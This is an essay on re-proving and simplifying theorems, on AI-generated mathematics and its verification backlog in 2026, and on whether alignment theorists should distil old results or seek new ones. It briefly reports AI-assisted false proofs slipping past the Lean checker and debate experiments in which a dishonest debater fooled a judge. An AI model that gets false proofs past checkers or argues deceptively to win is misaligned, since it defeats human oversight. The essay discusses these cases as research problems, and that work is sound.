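Karingula and Lovett's simpler proof gives weaker exponents. It requires N to be at least D⁴⁸⁶, whereas Alman and Vassilevska Williams's basic theorem requires only D¹⁸. A large group of AI agents searched for alternative strategies and possible simplifications, and Karingula and Lovett then refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

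Another result was reworked even faster. OpenAI released a refutation, dated 25 October, of the exponential-time hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. By 28 October, Lance Fortnow had reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bounds. He advised readers to start with O'Donnell's.

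### Tao's five stages

Tao's word "digestion" for his Jacobian post comes from a broader view of what happens to a proof after someone finds it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, divides problem solving into five stages:

1. **Generation:** someone, or some program, finds a proof.
2. **Verification:** people or proof assistants check that it is correct.
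3. **Exposition:** someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can understand it.
4. **Digestion:** the community accepts the result and starts to use it in its own work.
5. **Canonicalisation:** the result enters textbooks in its natural generality, connected to related results and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao argues that mathematicians could treat the first stage, producing a proof, as their goal because the later stages usually came with it. A person who found a hard proof normally understood it, and solving a hard problem tended to produce new techniques and train students. AI can produce a proof without any of this. Tao therefore expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant and backlogs to form at every later stage. The Erdős problems database already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions, and in many cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for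 them.

He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable, and the one where AI can help least. Slice rank, which began as Tao's rewriting of the cap set proof, is well into this stage. The 2026 results have readable expositions and some early uses, but a few months is too short for a settled textbook treatment.

Tao warns that exposition can be too polished, so that the hard steps of a proof look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that help readers see where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers. A shorter or smoother proof can therefore be worse for learning, although Bourgain's readers might have learned faster from a better explanation.

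Tao recommends giving less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people understand results. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This standard would be hard for the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis to meet. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), that proof reportedly consists of about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

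### The release of 722 manuscripts

The largest backlog so far arrived on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 groups of problems. Its internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI says the computing used was equivalent, on average, to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About half the results were unverified when published. Within days, according to the *Notes*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

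Three weeks before the release, Henry Cohn (2026) had described the problem it would create. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* borrows a term from programming, where technical debt is the future work that a quick solution leaves for others. He writes that AI solutions are often cryptic, badly motivated and full of unnecessary complications, even when they contain important new ideas. Human proofs often go through a similar stage, but their authors try to clean them up.

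Cohn also objects on behalf of the people who pose problems. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems to invite others to explore a subject. In return, those who solve one normally help others understand the solution and pose new problems. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and he counts this as a gain for himself too, because her solution opened up work he could contribute to. When a solution is impenetrable, the problem is no longer open, but others gain little from it. Cleaning up the solution is unpleasant, and the community gives less credit for it.

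DeMillo and Lipton (2026) published a harsher criticism in November, *The Industrialization of Noise*. Lipton also wrote the 2009 blog posts on Cantor's and Moser's proofs. In 1979 he and Richard DeMillo had argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. The two now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and make three objections to relying on proofs that only a computer has checked.

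The first is that the formal statement may not match the original question. In September OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow with an added force, and critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal one. Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that the checking software can have bugs. They report that in the summer of 2026, people using AI tools found ways to get false proofs past Lean, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that an independent checker also missed the errors. This is a good reason to check important results in more than one system. The objection matters less for the Jacobian counterexample, which has passed checks in Lean and Isabelle and can be confirmed by a student by hand.

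Their third objection is the most relevant to re-proving theorems. They argue that even a correct proof has "effectively zero" usefulness if it is unreadable, because nobody can reuse its techniques elsewhere. They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and explain the proof to the audience. The challenge is similar to Tao's rule about giving a talk, and the 3SUM result could meet it now that two people have written a clear account of the proof.

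### Can unread proofs be useful?

DeMillo and Lipton go too far on this point, because people can use a theorem without reading its proof. Ben Green and Tao needed only the truth of Szemerédi's theorem for the last step of their work on primes. Once the 3SUM assumption is refuted, it no longer provides evidence that other problems are hard, even if nobody has read the refutation. Knowing the answer also stops people from spending years trying to prove the opposite.

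Researchers may also be able to take techniques from proofs they have not fully checked. In *What the Machine Invented*, Ying Xie goes through 38 of the 372 groups and lists lemmas, constructions and inequalities that seem new, leaving their correctness and usefulness for later study. The list makes the release easier to search. Compiling it is also a form of reading, so it supports DeMillo and Lipton's view that someone has to extract the ideas before others can use them.

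Unread proofs can also do some harm. DeMillo and Lipton cite a warning Tao gave in October that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. William Thurston's terse proofs had a similar effect on the study of foliations, by his own account. If credit goes mainly to the first proof, an unreadable one could leave a problem formally solved but poorly understood for a long time.

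AI may learn to explain and simplify its own proofs. Tao expects its exposition to improve considerably, and OpenAI has promised better writing and citations in future releases. AI already helps with much of the rework. Tao discussed the Jacobian map with a chatbot and used it to confirm calculations, Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude for writing and checking details, and AI agents contributed to Karingula and Lovett's simplification. But in all three cases, people decided what needed explaining and took responsibility for the result.

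Cohn argues that nobody comes to understand mathematics deeply by passively absorbing an explanation, however good it is. Readers have to question the ideas and reconstruct them. If he is right, better AI explanations would help readers understand faster, but they would still have to do this work themselves.

David Harvey's experience with one of the manuscripts suggests how much work remains even with good AI help. The manuscript describes a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, a bound that Harvey had helped reach and most experts thought was the best possible. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that he relied on extensive discussions with Claude to understand the method. Two weeks after the release, he considered the result plausible but had not checked most of the details.

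## What the cases share, where they differ, and what data on reuse add

The reworked proofs of 2026 are too recent to judge by their consequences, but most of the older cases have a long enough record. In the table, the delay is the time from the new proof to the first use named in the row, and "none" means that both appeared in the same work.

| New proof | Kind | What later work took from it | Delay | Could the old proof have served? |
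|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncountable reals: Cantor, 1891 | Another method | The diagonal argument, used by Gödel | 40 years | Unlikely |
| Prime number theorem: Selberg and Erdős, 1948 | Another method | A route for the first machine-checked proof | 56 years | Yes, and better for most purposes |
| Szemerédi's theorem: Furstenberg, 1977 | Another method | A translation that gave the higher-dimensional theorem | 1 year | Yes, but decades later |
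| Szemerédi's theorem: Gowers, 1998–2001 | Another method | Uniformity norms, used on the primes | 3 years | Only for the last step |
| PCP theorem: Dinur, 2005 | Another method | Gap amplification, used for short checkable proofs | None | Not without codes found about 20 years later |
| Local lemma: Moser and Tardos, 2008–10 | Another method | A fast algorithm | None | No |
| Local lemma: Moser's talk, 2009 | Another method | Entropy compression, used for colourings | 2 years | Nearly |
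| Switching lemma: Razborov, early 1990s | Another method | An encoding, used on sunflowers | About 25 years | Probably not |
| Cap set bound: Tao, 2016 | Re-presentation | Slice rank, used on sunflowers and matrix multiplication | Months | Probably, for the early results |
| Löb's theorem: Payor, 2023 | A different theorem | A weaker rule that may suit probabilities | 6 weeks | Yes, except for probabilities |
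| Good regulator theorem: Wentworth, 2021 | Re-presentation, then a new theorem | A corrected belief about what the theorem shows | None | Yes |
| Good regulator theorem: Harwood, 2024 | Re-presentation | A version for partial information | Under 7 weeks | Probably |
| Power-seeking theorems: Turner and Tadepalli, 2022 | Simplification | Results about agents that are not optimal | None | Yes |
| 3SUM algorithm: Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026 | Simplification | A data structure that disproved three conjectures | None | Probably |
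| Jacobian counterexample: Tao, 2026 | Another method | Nothing yet | – | – |

### What the new proofs contributed

The most common contribution was a tool or definition that people could use without caring about the original theorem. Cantor's diagonal argument, Gowers's norms, Dinur's amplification, Razborov's encoding and Tao's slice rank are examples. Moser and Tardos instead contributed an algorithm, and Furstenberg linked ergodic theory to combinatorics.

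Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. Park and Pham similarly proved the Kahn–Kalai conjecture without the spreadness condition that earlier proofs relied on. Wentworth corrected a belief about the good regulator theorem, and the elementary proof of the prime number theorem corrected Hardy's belief that nobody was likely to find one. Some new proofs mainly made a result easier to learn. Newman's analytic proof of the prime number theorem is the clearest case, and Dinur's proof had this effect too.

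Simplicity was seldom what later researchers needed most. Gowers's proof is long and hard, and Furstenberg's requires a detailed theory of dynamical systems. The two simplifications in the table did lead to new results, but these appeared in the same papers as the simplifications, probably because the people who removed the unnecessary parts were also the first to see what else the argument could prove.

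In most of these cases, the old proof could have produced at least part of the later results, so the main benefit of the new proof was often to save time, about 25 years for the higher-dimensional version of Szemerédi's theorem.

Most of the delays are under four years, which is shorter than the 40 years between Cantor and Gödel would suggest. This is partly because recent proofs have had less time to be reused. A proof from 2016 cannot yet have a delay of 25 years, and anyone who had assessed Razborov's encoding in 2018 would have found some new switching lemmas but not its later use in work on sunflowers.

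### Why the elementary proof of the prime number theorem led to so little

The elementary proof competed with a method that was already better at tightening error terms, which number theorists wanted to do next. The original proofs of Szemerédi's theorem and the local lemma left much more room for improvement.

It also matters whether the main step of a proof makes sense outside the theorem. Resampling works for almost any collection of bad events that depend on independent variables, and slice rank applies to any three-dimensional array of numbers. Selberg's sieve, which applies to many problems, was much more productive than his fundamental formula, which is only about primes.

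The history of the PCP theorem shows that a new method can be useful without being better overall. Algebraic methods remained better in several respects, but Dinur's amplification could raise a small gap with little increase in the size of the instance, which nobody could then do with algebra.

This explanation relies on hindsight. Many people wrongly expected the elementary proof to lead to major innovations, while Lipton correctly predicted that Moser's argument would be useful. Two forecasts are too few to show whether experts can predict which proofs will be useful.

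### Famous successes cannot give a success rate

People know about most of the mathematical cases because of what followed from them. Suppose that ten new proofs of known theorems each led to an important result. The success rate would be one in two if mathematicians published 20 such proofs in that period, but one in 200 if they published 2,000. The ten stories would be the same either way, so we can't use such stories, however many we collect, to work out how often re-proving a theorem leads to an important result.

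The proofs that there are infinitely many primes give some idea of how many attempts the famous cases leave out. If Euler's is the only one of the 183 proofs in Meštrović's collection that founded a field, about 0.5% of them did. This figure probably understates how often new proofs are useful in research generally, because many people re-prove this theorem for pleasure, and a proof can be useful without founding a field.

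We can also count all the new proofs within a case instead of only the best one, which for the Kahn–Kalai conjecture adds the later short proofs that have had only modest consequences so far. This count is less biased than a list of famous proofs. But it still starts from theorems that attracted attention, and new proofs that nobody used are easy to miss because they rarely appear in the introductions of later papers, where historians would look. The alignment cases are less affected by this bias because the field has few successes to choose from, but they have also produced less so far.

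Asking mathematicians which proofs they admire would not solve the problem, because calling a proof beautiful gives little evidence that it is simple. In 2015 Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein reported a survey in which mathematicians rated how well various adjectives described a proof they had read. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty was almost unrelated to simplicity, and usefulness was separate from both.

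A better approach is to re-prove every theorem on a fixed list. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, did this for the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using three AI models. Each model received a proposition and the earlier material it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. An AI judge then compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation.

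Most of the new proofs followed Euclid's route at a different level of detail. The share that took a different route was about 7% for Claude Fable 5.1, 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. This share rose with the length of Euclid's proof, presumably because a longer argument leaves more room for alternatives. The study measured how often an attempt produces a proof by another method, but did not address whether any of those proofs is useful.

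Li and colleagues also found that the models reused less of the earlier work. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in Euclid's proofs. Some of this difference arises because Euclid often uses a definition without citing it. But the models also cited theorems from further back where Euclid cited recent ones. Their proofs were longer too, averaging between 375 and 702 words, depending on the model, compared with 314 in Heath's translation of Euclid.

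### Compression debt

Computer-checked libraries allow larger studies. Lean can list every earlier result that a proof depends on, so the data include theorems nobody uses as well as popular ones.

Much of this research treats mathematical knowledge as a form of compression. A definition built from earlier definitions can be short even though it is long when fully expanded. If every definition uses two from the layer below, one at the tenth layer stands for 1,024 basic symbols. In Mathlib, entries stay about equally short from layer to layer, while their fully expanded length grows exponentially. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) applies the same idea to theorems, proposing that a new theorem is useful largely to the extent that adding it to the known ones compresses the set of all provable statements. By that standard, a good theorem shortens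 many other proofs, however long its own proof is.

A December 2026 paper introduced *compression debt*, a measure of how much of a proof its author wrote out in full instead of splitting into named lemmas that later work can use. Suppose a 300-line proof establishes a general inequality along the way. If the inequality isn't stated as a separate lemma that others can cite, the next person who needs it has to extract it from the proof or prove it again.

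The paper covers 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. It also compares 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 projects led by people. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), a summary on a news site written by an AI model, reports the main results:

- People and AI agents are both less likely to build on a theorem with a higher compression debt.
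- Among theorems of the same length, the agents choose ones with as much debt as people do.
- The agents' own proofs have far more debt, and are about twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length.

Later review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years. If a human proof takes 100 lines and the agents' proof takes 2,000, cutting the agents' proof by 5% still leaves 1,900 lines.

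*OPAL* (2026), which tests AI agents on tidying whole Lean libraries, helps explain why the effect of maintenance is so small. When Mathlib contributors try to shorten proofs, the median change touches one file and deletes seven lines, because reviewers prefer changes they can check easily. Agents can work through much more code in one session. They removed about as much duplicated material when the prompt only named the problem as when it listed the locations, so finding duplicates seems to take them little effort.

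Better tools might therefore close much of the gap in length without necessarily making the proofs easier to reuse. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a system that competes to shorten individual Lean proofs. The competition scores each proof on its length, the computing needed to check it, and how many versions of Lean accept it. None of these scores rewards turning a step into a lemma that others could cite.

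### How much of the difference is due to AI

Mathlib is an unusual comparison because its contributors write for reuse and reviewers edit their work. Two other studies compared AI-written Lean code both with Mathlib and with human work that had a narrower purpose.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines the proofs of 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library. It uses the logical concept of a *cut*, an intermediate claim that a proof establishes once and then uses. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can always remove a cut by copying the claim's proof to every place that uses the claim, but this can make the whole proof enormously longer. In 1984 George Boolos gave an example that takes a few pages with cuts but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

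Ordinary cuts save much less. Suppose a claim takes s steps to prove and the proof uses it u times. By Aryal's count, stating the claim separately makes the whole proof shorter only if (u − 1)·s is greater than u + 1. This never happens for a claim used once, and it happens for a claim used twice only if its proof has at least four steps. In Mathlib, 74% of cuts are used once, so the purpose of those cuts is to organise the argument.

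Aryal found that 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's sample were larger with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The OpenAI proofs achieved 31% of the saving available from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of that gap comes from automated tactics, commands that make Lean search for a proof and then write out long certificates. Among proofs without automation, the figures were 55% and 86%. Automation also accounted for most of the extra length.

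*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-written libraries with three human-reviewed libraries, including Mathlib. It counted *inline claims*, which are facts proved inside a longer proof where no other theorem can cite them. It also counted results marked private, which other files cannot use.

As examples of human work with a narrower purpose, Asher and Pellegrino used a collection of one-off proofs that the Mathlib community keeps outside the main library, and Aryal used two research projects, each aimed at a particular theorem.

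| Measure | Source | Mathlib | Human, narrower purpose | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | Asher and Pellegrino | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Results marked private | Asher and Pellegrino | 1.1% | 3.3% | 14% to 37% |
| Steps per theorem | Aryal | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Unused assumptions | Aryal | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | Aryal | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |

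People who are trying to prove one particular theorem also write long proofs with unused assumptions and many inline claims, so these features are poor evidence of a style specific to AI. The private results and some of the extra intermediate claims are harder to explain by purpose. Aryal gives further evidence that purpose matters. A simple language model trained on Mathlib's text predicted the human research projects almost as poorly as OpenAI's. It predicted the parts of those human projects written for inclusion in Mathlib at least as well as Mathlib itself, though only two projects had such parts.

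Steps per theorem differ by a factor of about 1.5 between OpenAI's sample and Mathlib, far less than twenty. But the compression-debt paper covered main theorems, while nearly all of the roughly 36,000 theorems in Aryal's sample, drawn from 96 projects, are supporting results, so a long main proof barely affects the average.

The census also measured reuse directly, as the share of a library's text in results that the library uses exactly once. This share was 31% in Mathlib, 36% and 43% in the other two human-written libraries, and 37%, 42%, 51% and 61% in the AI-written ones, so two of the four AI-written libraries are within the human range. Asher and Pellegrino say that there are too few libraries to estimate the effect of authorship, and Mathlib has also had years of reorganisation that the newer libraries have not.

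### What the link between short proofs and reuse cannot show

In Lean, a proof that cites a theorem depends only on the theorem's statement. If someone replaced a ten-line proof with a thousand-line proof of the same statement, every later result would still work. So if shortening a proof makes people use the theorem more, as the compression-debt paper might suggest, the effect must be indirect.

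So the correlation must come from other things that tend to accompany a short proof. Basic facts are often easy to prove and widely useful. A theorem that many people cite attracts maintainers, who may then tidy its proof, so reuse could lead to shorter proofs. Careful authors may write tidy proofs and also choose statements general enough for others to apply. Splitting a proof into lemmas can also cause reuse directly, but then people reuse the lemmas, and the benefit comes from naming them and stating them generally.

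Even the direction of the correlation depends on the measure. In each library in the census, theorems that other results use contain more inline claims on average than unused theorems (0.28 versus 0.09 in Mathlib, and 3.47 versus 2.17 in the AI-written library Atlas). A likely reason is that libraries contain many trivial facts with one-line proofs that nobody needs. This shows how easily a theorem's difficulty or importance can distort such comparisons. It does not contradict the compression-debt paper, which used a different measure and compared theorems differently.

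These data also miss most of what made the historical cases valuable. If a Lean library in 1977 had contained Szemerédi's theorem, replacing his proof with Furstenberg's would have left the statement unchanged, and a count of citations to the theorem would not have shown the change. The gain came from using Furstenberg's method on other patterns. A citation count would show that use only if someone had stated the translation between dense sets and dynamical systems as a separate result. Slice rank would be easier to detect because Tao gave it its own definition.

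An experiment could separate cause from correlation. Researchers could take a few thousand theorems with long proofs and choose half at random. Agents of the kind that *OPAL* tests would then split the chosen proofs into general, named lemmas, leaving the main statements unchanged. After a year or two, the researchers could compare how often new work used the material in each half. A third group, in which agents only shortened the proofs, would show whether length matters when the number of available lemmas stays the same. Asher and Pellegrino suggest a more modest first step, checking whether their own statistics change as expected when people move material into Mathlib or deliberately fold its lemmas back into longer proofs.

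## Choosing between simplification and new results in alignment theory

An alignment theorist with a few free months must decide how to spend them before a two-year experiment on Lean libraries could finish. The mathematical cases offer some guidance, but alignment theory has fewer readers and much less checking than number theory, and both differences affect the choice between simplifying old results and seeking new ones.

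### Few readers and little refereeing

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and only a small share of them were theorists. In 2026, Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to automate much of alignment theory, gained a team for agent foundations, the field that studies idealised agents and includes Payor's lemma. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team has five members.

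Much of this work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, write that a few papers posted online attract deep scrutiny, while all but the most popular often get no expert review. They think traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and that machine learning conferences rush their reviewers and put too much weight on short-term capabilities.

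A small readership limits how much time a clearer proof can save. But the lack of refereeing makes simplification more valuable, because errors and overstatements survive longer and anyone who works carefully through an old result is more likely to find one. A simplification is also easy to publish on a forum that doesn't require a new theorem, though a forum post may do little for its author's career.

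### The case for distillation

AI researchers usually call this kind of rewriting *distillation*. The standard argument for it comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). If an explanation takes *a* hours to write and each of *N* readers needs *b* hours to understand it, the total time is *a* + *bN* hours. If an author spends 10 hours writing and 30 readers need 5 hours each, the total is 160 hours. If the author spends 40 hours and cuts each reader's time to 2 hours, the total falls to 100.

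A clearer explanation saves more time in total when more people read it. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours. Saving a second for each of a theory post's 30 serious readers would save only half a minute, so a distillation in alignment theory has to save each reader hours, or be useful in some other way, to be worth writing.

Research debt is the work of understanding that authors leave to their readers. Olah and Carter use the term to cover ideas that nobody has fully digested as well as badly explained ones. They point out that a good explanation often changes the idea, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. If so, a field cannot leave distillation, the work of producing such explanations, to people who aren't good enough for research. Olah and Carter thought many researchers wanted to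 do this work but had no career path, training or role models, because their colleagues did not see it as a real contribution.

*Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022) applied the argument to alignment. Wentworth had recently spent so long explaining a piece of his own work that he published the post about two months after working out the rough mathematics, and he still wasn't satisfied with the explanation. He proposed two roles. An independent distiller would explain published work, while an "adjunct" distiller would work alongside a researcher and regularly write up that person's thinking. He expected the scarce skills to be inventing good examples and extracting the intuitive story from a mathematical argument.

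### Attempts to reward distillation

Olah and Carter's essay appeared in Distill, an online journal whose founders hoped that formal publication would make explanations count as academic work. When the journal announced a pause after about five years, its editors no longer believed this (Distill, 2021). Open-minded institutions had taken good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones had not changed their minds. The editors concluded that authors were held back mainly by the effort involved and the need for both scientific and design skills. The volunteer editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, and several burned out.

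Wentworth's call in April 2022 coincided with several smaller efforts. The student group EA UC Berkeley ran a contest with prizes of up to $2,500 and received 48 entries from 26 universities. Its organiser thought the main benefit was finding promising students. A six-week course followed in September. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes it as a kind of study circle.

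A later reviewer of Wentworth's post on LessWrong thought this "distillation wave" had produced some great results but many mediocre ones, and had begun to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. Wentworth had asked for distillers who would invest in the skill, but contests and training programmes mostly produced distillations by beginners. This is one person's impression, and neither the reviewer nor the contest's organiser measured whether researchers used the distillations.

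The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* is a well-known success in the field. Some alignment researchers regard it as a distillation because it set out ideas that many in the field already used. It was long and carefully argued, and its authors already knew the subject well.

The Alignment Journal doesn't require strict novelty. It will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work", as well as refutations and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. However, it rejects surveys without deep synthesis, and each paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a public "reviewer abstract" covering its strengths, its caveats and who should read it. The journal plans to pay for these abstracts, which are short distillations by someone who has just studied the paper closely.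 It planned to open to all authors in October 2026, so it is too early to judge how well this approach works.

### The case against

Simplifying results is worth little if the results themselves are weak. In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one reader argued that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard. One example is "counterlogicals", statements about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Ordinary logic has no useful account of them, so someone has to decide on philosophical grounds which properties they should have. A working mathematician agreed with the reader.

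Even the more practical parts of the theory have few settled results. One example is scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help supervise AI systems as they become more capable. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that nobody can yet prove it would work, even in a toy setting.

But a shortage of good definitions is also a reason to restate results. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own work. In a preprint he never submitted to a journal, new definitions made his second-best theorem easy to state and prove. The groundwork would have meant redoing about a dozen classical papers with slightly more general axioms, and he balked at writing out hundreds of pages of detail. He considers the new language,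 especially two of the definitions, the real innovation. Using one of them to solve a classical problem brought him far more recognition. A 700-page book later adopted the language and filled in much of the missing groundwork.

Alignment theory also has some negative results that are worth stating clearly. In experiments by Beth Barnes at OpenAI, people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate. Irving says this problem is easy to express as a theoretical model but still has no good solution. A clear model of the obstacle helps people who might solve it. By contrast, rewriting the existing work on counterlogicals will not help much until somebody has a better idea of what they are.

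A second worry is that clear accounts can entrench a wrong framework. Demski argues in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) that an elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard, but AI can now supply one for almost any idea. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions describe the world. A polished but wrong model might therefore attract more followers than a better one that is still rough.

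Leaving a result hard to read does little to stop its flaws from spreading, though. The good regulator theorem spread for decades through a paper that was hard to read, and people exposed its weakness by restating it. The risk of spreading a flawed result is probably greatest when the person rewriting it takes its assumptions on trust, as beginners tend to. Listing the assumptions, with an example where the result does not apply, reduces this risk and takes little extra work.

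Time may also be short. Gillen writes that his team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. A short timeline would weaken the case for new theorems as much as for simplifications. It would matter most for work whose benefits are far off, such as a simplification justified only by the chance that someone may build on it one day. A clearer proof would still help a colleague who needs to understand the result this month.

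Finally, AI may soon do the rewriting. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI to be at least as creative as the best human mathematicians before long. A single public explanation may also be less necessary if each reader can ask AI for a personal one. The Alignment Journal thinks reading and writing through AI could change what a paper looks like.

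For anyone who wants to avoid work that AI will soon do, proofs are the first thing to avoid, because AI already proves theorems better than it explains them. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. That same month, Pixton (2026) wrote in *LLMs in math 2026* that language models had only that year become a net help to his understanding of mathematics, and that the effect was still relatively small. Karagila (2026) reports in *Blog posts from 2026* that most mathematicians he has talked to are in no particular rush to read the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October.

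Rules about AI writing also affect this choice. The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, while LessWrong automatically rejects posts that its filter classifies as written or edited with AI. The filter rejected alkjash's *AI safety for mathematicians*, the kind of introduction that distillers write.

### How alignment theorists use AI provers

Demski's post describes in detail how he and Anson Berns spent about two months using AI to study when people can justifiably trust an AI system. They modelled both the people and the AI as logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Demski worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to verify everything in Lean. He and Berns exchanged their raw AI conversations so each could generate summaries of the parts that interested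 him.

Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal theorem statements. Instead, he questioned the AI about whether they matched the claims in ordinary mathematical writing, and several times this uncovered large gaps. He is not confident that the method was faster than working without AI, but he felt able to keep making progress in a way he hadn't before.

Understanding the results has been slower. When he wrote the post, Demski had already spent a couple of weeks working through them himself, and he expected to need at least a couple more to write a rough draft in his own words. He calls the backlog "intellectual debt". Lean can help only with the mathematics, but the mathematics also has to match the written explanation, the explanation has to match his intuitions, and his intuitions have to match reality.

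Others have made less progress. Gillen says his team joined Resolution partly to use AI, but he is not sure how much this will help. Resolution is not confident that automated research will work in time, because language models make mistakes and some errors of judgement are very hard to catch.

AI also increases the number of open questions. While the mathematician Lionel Levine was writing a survey to draw mathematicians into AI safety, Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas. He has put them online for others to work on. If many alignment problems are ill-defined, sorting such a list may take more expertise than producing it.

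### A worked comparison

We can compare a simplification with an attempt at a new result by measuring both in hours of researchers' time. Suppose both would take the author equally long, so the author's time doesn't affect the comparison.

- Value of a simplification = R × h + p × V + q × E. Here R is the number of readers and h the hours each of them saves. The chance of a later result that the old version would not have produced is p, and V is what that result would be worth. The chance of finding an error is q, and E is the time the error would otherwise have cost other people.
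- Value of a new result = s × (U − A). Here s is the chance of success, U is the value of the result's uses, and A is the total time other people spend absorbing it.

All the numbers below are invented, and only show how the quantities interact.

| | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | 30 readers × 5 hours | 150 |
| Possible later result | 5% × 2,000 hours | 100 |
| Possible error found | 10% × 300 hours | 30 |
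| **Simplification** | | **280** |
| **New result** | 25% × (2,000 − 30 readers × 20 hours) | **350** |

The new result is ahead by 70 hours. The two would break even if the simplification had 44 readers instead of 30, if the new result had a 20% chance of success instead of 25%, or if the chance of a later result were 8.5% instead of 5%.

We know least about the chance of a later result, because the famous cases cannot give a success rate. At a 0.5% chance, the simplification would be worth 190 hours, and at 20%, it would be worth 580. One could reasonably hold either estimate, so the formula cannot settle the general question. It is more useful for a particular theorem, where we can at least count the readers.

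Short timelines can reduce the value of both options. If superintelligence arrives before anybody can build on the simplification, the simplification loses the 100 hours counted for a later result and is worth 180. If the new result is also useful for only half as long, it is worth 25% × (1,000 − 600), or 100. The simplification is then worth more, but only because we assume that all 30 of its readers will read it soon.

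Suppose next that AI makes proofs easy to produce. The table adds one change at a time, except in the last row. The last column gives the number of readers the simplification needs to break even with the new result, which has 30 readers in every row.

| Situation | New result | Simplification | Readers to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI provers | 350 | 280 | 44 |
| AI raises the chance of success to 75% | 1,050 | 280 | 184 |
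| Other people would soon have found most of the same results | 263 | 280 | 27 |
| AI proofs also take 40 hours to read, and a simplification saves 20 of them | 150 | 730 | 1 |
| AI explains as well as it proves | 263 | 70 | 184 |

In the second row, proofs take little effort to produce, which strongly favours new results. The third row assumes that only a quarter of the new result's net value is due to the researcher, because other people have the same AI models and would have produced the rest anyway. In the fourth row, understanding becomes the bottleneck, and the simplification is worth almost five times as much. In the last row, AI removes this bottleneck too, so reading a proof takes 20 hours again, and only a quarter of the simplification's value is due to the person who wrote it.

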